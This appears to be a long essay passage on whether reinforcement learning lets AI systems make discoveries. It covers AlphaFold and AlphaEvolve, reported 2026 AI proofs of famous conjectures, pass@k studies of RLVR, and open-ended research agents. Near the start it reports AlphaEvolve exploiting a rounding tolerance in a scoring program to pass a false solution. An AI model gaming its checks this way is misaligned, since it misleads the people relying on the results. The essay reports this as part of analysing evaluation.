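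DeepMind reported that on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. The mathematician Terence Tao later tested it with colleagues on dozens of problems and found that it was good at exploiting weaknesses in the scoring program, such as a tolerance for rounding errors that let a false solution through. An automatic check is useful only if it measures exactly what people want, and even in mathematics, writing one that does can take several attempts.

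AlphaFold 2 is probably the most useful of these systems. Hassabis writes that more than three million researchers use its database, which covers 200 million proteins, and he and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. But it learned from known examples rather than by trial and error. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had deposited well over 100,000 experimental results since the 1970s. The network took the sequences of a protein and its relatives as input, predicted the position of each atom, and learned from the differences between the predicted and measured positions.

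Part of the training looks a little like self-play. An early version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, and the researchers added its more confident predictions to the training data. The only checks on these predictions were the network's own confidence and the experimental structures it continued to train on, whereas in Go the result of each game corrects the program's mistakes.

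| System | Move | Simulator | Score | Use of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Subtract a simple term | Exact arithmetic | −1 for each move | RL on its own games, plus imitation of random solved puzzles |
| AlphaDev | Add an instruction | Running the program | Correctness, and speed or length | RL on its own games |
| AlphaProof | Take a step in a proof | Lean | A complete proof, −1 for each step | RL, after learning from human text and proofs |
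| AlphaEvolve | Change a program | Running the program | Chosen for each problem | None during the search |
| AlphaFold 2 | None | None | Distance from measured structures, in training only | None |

None of the five systems played against an opponent, so they did not use self-play in the strict sense. AlphaTensor is the best evidence that AlphaGo Zero's method can make discoveries outside games. AlphaDev is further evidence, though its discovery was smaller, and AlphaProof shows that the method combines well with human knowledge. AlphaEvolve is evidence that search works when it has a good automatic score, whether or not the system doing the searching learns. AlphaFold 2 came from the same company as AlphaGo but used a different method, so it supports machine learning in general and provides almost no evidence about learning by trial and error.

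### The theorems of 2026

Language models produced the most impressive results in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all found by an internal version of its Astra model using about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic structure that finite rearrangements cannot approximate. Nobody had known whether such groups existed.

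Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, gives good reason to think that researchers care about these ten problems, though outsiders sometimes suspect AI companies of picking problems no one cares about. Yuen, a complexity theorist, had spent a couple of years on one of them as a graduate student, and wrote of several others, "I feel their importance in my bones."

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether a smoothly moving fluid can break down. The proof, explained in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), shows that it can, because solutions to the equations can develop a singularity (a point where the motion stops being smooth) in finite time.

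On 6 October the company released several hundred more results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picks out two that theoretical computer scientists had pursued for decades, the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL.

The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which each point in a network needs one of k colours. Each link has a rule that, once you colour one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by choosing a colour for one point and following the links. For puzzles with no perfect solution, the conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring satisfies even 1%. (NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The percentages can be as close to 100 and 0 as one likes.)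 Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) says such problems can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation. Aaronson explains that, if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method on many practical optimisation problems.

L = BPL is the theorem that a computer with very little memory, roughly enough to remember a few positions in a long input, can solve the same problems with or without random coin flips.

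Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. Within a day, before anyone had fully understood the proof, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code spreads information over a longer message so that a quick test can detect errors. Earlier work had used the long code and the short code, and Moshkovitz wrote that this was neither. She also complained that the paper was nearly impossible to read without AI help, and she still suspects that a more natural proof exists. Because she knew the earlier attempts very well, her opinion is better evidence of originality than AlphaGo's estimate that people would play Move 37 once in 10,000 times.

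Other results contradicted what experts believed. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any transformation of its data if it could consult a suitable table of answers. Most researchers expected that it could not, but the model proved that it could. The model also found a method of multiplying n × n matrices whose running time grows as n^(9/4). Doubling the size of the matrices then multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 for the best earlier methods of this kind and 6.9 for AlphaTensor's method in Z₂. Fawzi and colleagues had noted that research into this long-run growth does not produce practical algorithms, so AlphaTensor's method may still be more useful for matrices of ordinary size.

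On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a well-known estimate. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof, which also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Three days later, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture often described as a warm-up for P versus NP. OpenAI released its own proof the same day.

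The theorem VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is easy to compute by adding and multiplying. The permanent has the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus, and the theorem states that no method of adding and multiplying can compute it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size, n. Aaronson (2026) compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI's gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Luck is a poor explanation because two companies solved the same problem with different models.

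In December an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves every point of a space according to a linear rule. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. The model built an operator that does not. The mathematician Per Enflo, who had found the first such operator on a more general kind of space, had argued in a 2023 preprint that none exists on a Hilbert space.

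### What is public about the training

The companies have said little about how much of this came from RL. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* gives 28 August as the start of training for the model behind the September and October results. The company set it to work on the Millennium Prize problems only four days later, so the model presumably built on an earlier one. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimated the computing used at an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. It did not describe the training data, the rewards or the role of an automatic check in either.

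A Google language model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the company's account, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google trained the model using RL on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, and gave it good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach the questions. OpenAI reached the same standard with a core team of three researchers working for two months. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that the team deliberately used general RL methods, including for tasks that are hard to verify, rather than building a special system for mathematics.

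RL therefore very likely contributed to the 2026 results. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, all these models first learned from a vast amount of human writing, including most published mathematics. Researchers also disagree about whether RL with automatic checks gives a language model new abilities or mostly makes it more reliable at things it could already do. The theorems are strong evidence for combining RL with training on human writing, but much weaker evidence for RL alone.

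### Who chose the problems

People chose nearly all of the problems. OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes, quoted at length in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), begins with a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The company then set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others.

The rumour had a basis. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing about their work. He asked whether the model had looked at their drafts in Codex and was told that it did not look up user data. When he asked whether it had been trained on them, he got no answer. This doesn't affect whether the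 proof is correct, but it does affect how much the model found for itself, because it helps to know that a problem has just become solvable, and roughly how.

The October release is better evidence in this respect, since nobody can have had advance news about hundreds of problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI also disclosed the number of attempts, which was about 4,000 according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Aaronson counts 372 results, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706, so the success rate would be roughly 9% or 18%. Either rate is very high for research problems, though it leaves most of them unsolved.

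A person was more closely involved in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had interested Alpöge since his student days. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody can yet say how far Claude would have got without his choice of direction.

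### Which doubts the results refute

After these theorems, it is no longer reasonable to think that AI can only repeat or rearrange what people have already done. Experts had searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. As recently as 2026, Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and Williams reports that superforecasters gave AI only a 10% chance of solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

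AI has solved problems that required more than trying many candidates and testing each one quickly. That approach fits the Jacobian conjecture, where the hard part was finding a counterexample, but the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture needed a new construction and a long argument about it. A system can also learn from a wide range of practice problems instead of an opponent of equal strength.

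The results also weaken one of Byrnes's doubts about language models. He thought a model could not build a new field while holding everything in its context window. No context window holds 17 million lines of Lean, so Claude must have relied on stored results that it could not see all at once. Knowledge accumulated in the files even though the model's weights stayed the same. But Byrnes had also said that the additions must be "actually good", and Lean ensured that they were. In a field without a checker, the same arrangement could accumulate mistakes just as fast.

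Byrnes's distinction between checking and discernment needs some adjustment too. For Navier–Stokes, the agents found their argument first, and another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. OpenAI's August results came in the same order. Lean confirmed these arguments after the search was over, so during the search the models must have had fairly good judgement about whether a mathematical argument works. They may have acquired it through training on problems with automatic checks, in which case it still worked without those checks, at least within mathematics.

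### What a proof checker cannot decide

Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Checking the meaning takes extra work. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. The auditors also expanded every definition in the statement to make sure that it was about Hilbert spaces, because the checkers would just as easily have accepted a proof about the more general Banach spaces, where counterexamples had been known for decades.

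A checked proof may also explain very little. Alpöge tried to produce a version of his proof for human readers. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may well contain such an advance, but it is currently too long and too rough for anyone to tell, and rechecking its steps by computer can't settle the question.

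Most importantly, a checker does not help mathematicians decide what to prove. Aaronson writes that everyone in mathematics who cared about "solving crisply-stated problems" is now in the same position as Moshkovitz. The Riemann hypothesis is one such problem, and Bernhard Riemann had to state it first, in 1859. In the fields that Byrnes lists as lacking an automatic judge, such as military strategy, people often disagree about what would count as a solution. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still "struggle to plan a wedding". Patel expects the progress to spread through AI research, but that research also relies on measures that people have chosen.

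One recent result is a small exception. Before Alpöge's proof, researchers at Anthropic had asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found a different result, which nobody had asked for, about the zeta function, the function at the centre of the hypothesis. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. It had apparently recognised that a by-product of a failed attempt was worth keeping, a kind of judgement that a proof checker cannot provide. Alpöge and a colleague then studied the result to work out what was new and how it related to earlier work.

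## Whether training adds new abilities and carries them to unfamiliar tasks

The language models that proved theorems in 2026 had learned from human writing before their RL began, and outsiders can't test those earlier versions, so it's hard to say what RL added. Several groups have compared smaller, public models before and after RL. Others have tested whether RL on one set of tasks helps with tasks outside that set.

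### Pass@k and the problem of silence

Most of the first kind of work concerns verifiable-reward training, or RLVR. A language model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. To find out whether the model could already solve the problem before this training, researchers let the starting model try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

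1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If RLVR then raises its pass@1 to 60%, training may only have made a rare solution common, because the starting model could already solve the problem.

That would still be useful. Without an automatic check, people can't easily tell which of 256 answers is right, so they need a model whose first answer is usually good. But it would be much less than AlphaGo Zero achieved.

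There is also a reason to expect RLVR to struggle with problems that the starting model almost never solves. A common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, and the others get about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 1%, this happens in about 92% of groups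 (0.99⁸). With a success rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one group in 12,500 contains a correct answer. Go self-play avoids this problem because one player wins every game.

### The case that RLVR only sharpens

The dispute started with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds.

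In one experiment the researchers followed a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training and tested it on 821 olympiad-level problems that it had not practised:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) nearly tripled, but the number of problems it could solve at all fell by about 43. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model solved 23 at least once before training and 19 afterward, all of them among the original 23.

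To check whether the starting models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found at least one sound solution for most of them. Guessing was a concern because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing is nearly useless because code has to pass a set of tests.

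Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. The distilled model did better than the model it started from at every number of attempts. So these models could learn new ways of reasoning, but they learned them from a stronger model and not by trial and error.

### Testing whether the curves really cross

For about a year, both sides treated the crossing curves as established. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, checked whether chance could explain them in nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. At the usual limits on answer length, only one model showed an early gain and a later loss that were both statistically convincing, and that one only narrowly. This doesn't refute the crossings, because tests on 1,000 problems often miss a small loss. Yang estimated that, for one of the models,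 the test would detect the apparent loss only about a fifth of the time.

The length limit mattered a lot because a checker marks an unfinished answer as wrong, and starting models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), one starting model reached the limit in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version. Yang then raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. Two small trained models fell behind their starting model by about 2 percentage points at 128 attempts, while two larger ones did not detectably fall behind.

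Yang also looked at individual problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Performance on hard problems improved on average, and the loss at large k came from the 2 to 3% of previously solved problems on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. On most of these, it still failed when Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution. If this happens on a practice problem, GRPO can't correct it, because a group of eight identical wrong answers gives it nothing to learn from.

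*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar mixture of gains and losses. After training with a standard method, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4%. The original claim, that trained models solve hardly anything new, is therefore too strong. But the gain was small and the losses roughly cancelled it, so this result falls well short of showing a steady expansion of ability.

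### When better steps make a new solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accept that RLVR sharpens what a model can already do, but argue that this is enough to create new abilities. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

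To test this, they used four invented algebra systems, one based on the rotors of a simplified Enigma machine, so the problems could not have appeared in the models' earlier training. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable in at least one attempt in eight. The average success rate on these was about 60%.

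A model that fails 128 times may still be able to solve the problem. In the five-step example, the starting model has a 73% chance of failing that often, but given 1,000 attempts it would succeed at least once 91% of the time. Someone on Yue's side could argue that the ability was there all along, though this argument gets weaker as tasks get longer. If a task had 20 steps and the model got each one right 30% of the time, it would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. Counting one success in 29 billion as an existing ability would mean that a program that plays random moves can already play brilliant Go, so for long tasks, making the steps reliable is as good as learning something new.

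But this only helps if the model can already take each step and can work out how the steps fit together. The evidence on the second condition is mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems, where solving the second requires the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings) then solved 69% of chains of three such problems, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, reusing pieces of calculation in unfamiliar arrangements, but they remained unreliable on some lopsided ones.

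*OMEGA* (2025) reports more discouraging results: RL produced strong results on separate mathematical skills, but the gains often did not carry over to problems that combined two of them. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These findings are compatible with the more hopeful ones. In Countdown or a chain of problems, it is fairly obvious how to join the pieces, whereas a new strategy may need a piece the model lacks.

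Cai and colleagues had each of five models attempt every problem up to 256 times, then chose about 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of that model's ability. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, returned to ordinary RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Across the five models, the starting versions had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases, and 226 of these became solvable after training. The method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

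Each model received only about 60 worked solutions, so a good curriculum may achieve a lot with little help. But because the models had that help, the result does not show that trial and error alone can get past the limit. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. One model that had already been trained for long reasoning solved only 5 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 in 256 attempts. The cap on answer length may have cut off many of its answers, as in Yang's tests, in which case part of the improvement could come from learning to finish in time.

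The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests that studies often disagree because some of their starting models were better suited to the tasks than others. It describes ProRL, a project that continued RL for much longer than usual. On some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar tasks, the set of problems the model could solve kept growing, while on other tasks it stopped growing.

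### What changes inside a solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact points at which RL makes a difference. They ran a starting model and its RL-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The starting model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. They also tried smaller interventions:

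| How the solution was written | Correct at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Starting model alone | 10.0% |
| Starting model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, taking its own first choice wherever the models differed | 14.7% |
| Starting model, with the trained model's choice wherever they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The word "Alright" alone recovered about a third of what RL had added. It presumably prompts the model to use a more careful style of solution that it had met in earlier training, which fits the view that RL brings out existing abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports this view. It found that RLVR changed which outputs a model produced but not how the model represented arithmetic errors internally.

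However, a few changed decisions can matter a lot. The mixed solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices, and each one affects everything written after it. A Go player who received perfect advice on ten moves per game would also be far stronger. Zhang and colleagues also found that simply making the starting model favour its own likely solutions more strongly did not produce the same gain, and brought no consistent improvement on the AIME problems. RL therefore contributed choices that the starting model would not usually have made, even if it was capable of making them.

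The mixture also solved more problems when given 256 attempts, 67.5% compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Running two models at once takes more computation, but the result suggests that a model can become more accurate without losing so much variety.

### Why Go was different

Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with AlphaGo Zero. There are vastly more ways to write a solution than to play a game of Go, so a language model that began with random text would almost never earn a reward. Training on human writing makes the first rewards possible, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to text it already assigns high probability. Attempts that stray far from such text are mostly nonsense.

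AlphaGo Zero did not start from a model trained on human games. At the start, no practical number of attempts would have let it beat a professional, so RL clearly added the ability. Search and random noise helped by leading it to moves to which its network assigned low probability. Standard RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) includes neither and can learn only from answers that the model writes. It therefore lacks part of what made self-play work, although AlphaProof shows that search can be added.

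### Easier versions of the same video game

An ability that RL has certainly created may still fail as soon as the task changes, as the weaknesses of Go programs show. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in perhaps the simplest possible way, by changing one thing about each Atari game that RL agents had learned, usually to make the game easier.

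In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle. In an altered version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and agents that rely on watching the paddle play worse. Another change, to a game about crossing a busy road, stops all the cars.

For comparison, about 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the original and 15 on an altered version. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, more than 900 hours of play at normal speed, but most of their scores fell sharply. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost over half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

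The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. For the human study, the researchers chose variations that most agents had found difficult and that they expected people to find easy. People could also keep learning while they played the altered game, but the agents could not. The earlier paper *HackAtari* (2024) found that agents can learn altered games if they train on them. So an agent can learn to handle a road full of stationary cars, but training in moving traffic does not prepare it to do so. Since the altered games hardly differ from the originals, this failure is strong evidence against assuming that skill at a game reflects general understanding.

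### Practising in many worlds

One remedy is to vary the training. DeepMind's XLand is a simulated 3D playground in which a program generates the terrain, objects and goals. AdA, the agent that kept showing new abilities for about a month, trained in a later version of XLand. It gets several tries at an unfamiliar task and uses its memory of earlier tries to do better, without further training its network. Raileanu told Air Street Press that DeepMind's agents adapted to new simulated environments far faster after this kind of training, in some cases faster than humans.

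These tests differed more from the training than the altered Atari games did, because the agents had not seen the tasks before. But the same generator had made all the tasks, the agents' bodies and the physics stayed the same, and a computer could always check whether an agent had reached the goal. AdA shows that RL can teach a system to experiment and adapt within a large family of tasks, though a laboratory would be outside that family.

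*Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues, including David Silver, describes a more general kind of transfer, in which a learning rule developed in some environments worked in others. An RL rule determines how a system changes after each experience. People designed AlphaGo Zero's rule, but a computer program searched for this one. Many agents learned in simulated environments using a shared rule, which the program adjusted so that they earned more reward. The resulting rule outperformed several leading human-designed rules in environments not used in the search.

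This is a useful discovery and good evidence of transfer, since a rule that only suited the original games would have failed elsewhere. The rule improved learning, but the new environments, like the original games, were simulated and had scores, and each new agent still had to practise in them at length.

### From poker to mathematics

Language models make transfer between less similar tasks possible because they can attempt almost any task in words. In the SPIRAL project (2025), a language model was trained with RL to win simple text games against itself, including Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Its scores on mathematics tests improved, although the games contained no mathematics problems.

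The transfer from poker to school mathematics may be less impressive than the difference between the subjects suggests, because the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from human writing. The games may have taught it to use that knowledge better, for instance by considering cases one at a time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one opening word recovered a third of the gain from RL on mathematics, so a higher score after playing poker need not mean that skill at poker carried over.

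In *OpenSIR*, Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to mathematics rather than a game. A model wrote problems and then solved them, starting from the single problem "What is 1+1?" It earned more reward for writing problems that were moderately hard for it and unlike earlier ones. Average scores on seven mathematics tests rose by 3.6 points for two general models and 3.1 points for two models already trained for reasoning. The two reasoning models also gained 4.4 and 4.8 points on tests covering other subjects. When the researchers left out the reward for variety, less of the improvement carried over.

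In this training, the model attempted each problem several times, and its most common answer counted as correct, with no outside program to check it. The most common answer is usually right on problems that are not too hard, which is presumably why the scores rose. But the method also rewards wrong answers when they are common, a weakness similar to that of the judge that could not tell convincing bad ideas from good ones. Yang's work shows that RL can make a model repeat a wrong answer almost every time, and a majority vote would then count that answer as correct.

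### Practice at making discoveries

For science, the most relevant question about transfer is whether practice at investigating some things makes a system better at investigating others. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents 27 families of tasks for measuring and training skill at investigation. Each task hides a fact, such as a fault in a circuit or the rule behind a set of numbers. The agent can run a limited number of experiments before submitting an answer, which a program checks.

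To prevent shortcuts, Lorup included a difficulty level only if a scripted ideal investigator solved at least 75% of trial cases and the best plausible method without proper reasoning solved at most 25%. In some families, an agent could solve nearly every case by running every allowed experiment in a fixed order and analysing the results perfectly. In the rule-finding family, the same approach solved between 2% and 28% of cases, so the agent has to choose its experiments well, as Byrnes says scientists do.

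A model with 9 billion parameters then trained on its own successful attempts, a method closely related to RL. Its success rate on new cases from the families it had practised rose from 9.0% to 14.8%, partly because it made fewer formatting errors in its actions. It improved less on families that Lorup had kept out of the training.

A separate experiment used full RL on two kinds of simulated laboratory work. The model's success rate on new cases of a kind it had practised rose from 22% to 72%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general model, reached at most 45% under the same limits on answer length. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, with more room to reason, Flash scored 85% and the trained model 61%. The 50-point gain also came from a single training run, and the new cases differed from the practice cases mainly in what was hidden.

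In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied discovery in AI research. In their tasks, an agent has to invent part of a learning algorithm, such as the loss that an image classifier tries to reduce. The agent can test its ideas on some datasets, but it is scored on others that it never sees. A generator can produce about 100 billion such tasks, and DiscoBench is a small, fixed set for testing.

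In one experiment, researchers varied the number of different tasks an agent practised on but kept the total number of practice rounds at 30. In fields of machine learning not covered in practice, the agent's Elo rating was 983 after practising on one task and 1,024 after practising on 30 tasks. With that difference, the agent trained on 30 tasks would win about 56% of comparisons with the agent trained on one, and the margins of error overlap. In fields covered in practice, the rating rose from 965 to 1,067, equivalent to winning about 64% of comparisons.

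Raileanu, one of the researchers, considers this an encouraging early sign that systems can learn to discover. But the agent's network never changed, so the result is not evidence about RL. Instead, another language model rewrote the agent's instructions after each round. Practice on a single task produced instructions full of details about that task, while practice on 30 produced more general advice on how to do machine-learning research. Better advice did not yet make the agents good researchers. In the main tests, agents built on three open models, all since surpassed by newer ones, scored lower on average than the standard human-designed algorithms, which they would have been allowed to copy.

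## Discovery when no score is given

Every task in the practice experiments of Goldie, Lorup and others ended in a score. The main views differ most over what AI can do without one. If machines can make discoveries only where someone supplies a score, agents given only an open research question should lose direction or settle for trivial findings. In October 2026, two researchers came close to testing this directly.

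### Three papers with the findings removed

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from three machine-learning papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR, a leading conference. They also gave the agents the equipment to study each question, but withheld the papers' findings and blocked web access. They then counted how many of the findings the agents reached.

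The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community that its developers had previously tested only on tasks with a score. Each run starts with six agents, of which three use Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses GPT-5.5. They choose their own topics, ask a coding assistant to run experiments, write to one another, and publish papers in a shared archive if an automated reviewer accepts them. A run lasts 300 rounds, and each agent takes one turn per round. Most agents must leave after 150 rounds, but a successor can take over their notes. At the end, another AI agent combines the results into a report of about 8,000 words.

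Du and Chung added two mechanisms to make up for the missing score. In the first, one agent becomes the Supervisor. The other agents must each send it a proposal explaining why human researchers would care about their topic, then keep to that topic for at least 60 rounds. The Supervisor enforces this but may not suggest topics. In the second, called Meta Reflection, each agent must stop every 50 rounds and review its own work in the role of an outside expert.

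Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. A part counted only if the final report stated essentially the same thing and gave evidence for it. GPT-5.5 marked the reports. An author of one of the papers also marked six of them, without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgements.

Two other systems had the same questions and equipment, and at least as much time for experiments. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, a lead agent delegates work to others. AI Scientist-v2 searches through a tree of possible experiments, and the researchers tried it with three different language models. These are the shares of the findings that each system recovered, averaged over three runs:

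| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an RL agent that pushes boxes in a puzzle game make plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs follow a few simple patterns? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with a memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station's agents did best on the first steps of an investigation. In the box-pushing task, they recovered 99% of the findings about where the network stores information on future moves, but only about 60% of the findings on how its plans develop and whether changing the stored information changes the plan. They did not discover that the network plans both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In the language-model task, they found all the evidence that the simple patterns exist, but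 only 19% of the findings about using the patterns to predict or generate text.

The average was 61.2% after 100 rounds and rose only 1.5 points over the next 200. Du and Chung conclude that shorter runs may be enough. But open-ended discovery, as Byrnes describes it, requires later work to keep building on earlier work, and judging by the average, Station's agents had nearly stopped making progress after a third of the run. They may have found other things in the remaining time that the marking would not have counted.

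### Drifting back to a number

Agents scored lowest on the third task, which was to explain how networks represent time and forget old information. This was partly because many of them instead tried to make small networks remember more, which gave them a number to improve. The agents recovered only 7% of the findings about how some networks abruptly forget.

Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Critics of the inference from games to open-ended discovery would expect this effect, since the agents had no score and looked for one.

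The Supervisor and Meta Reflection helped somewhat. When Du and Chung removed both and repeated the box-pushing task, recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The agents also changed topic sooner, after 55.5 rounds on average instead of 67.0, though the 60-round rule would by itself account for some of that difference. One agent had been studying how the network tracks walls and corridors, which never move. Meta Reflection led it to apply the same analysis to the boxes, which the network has to plan for.

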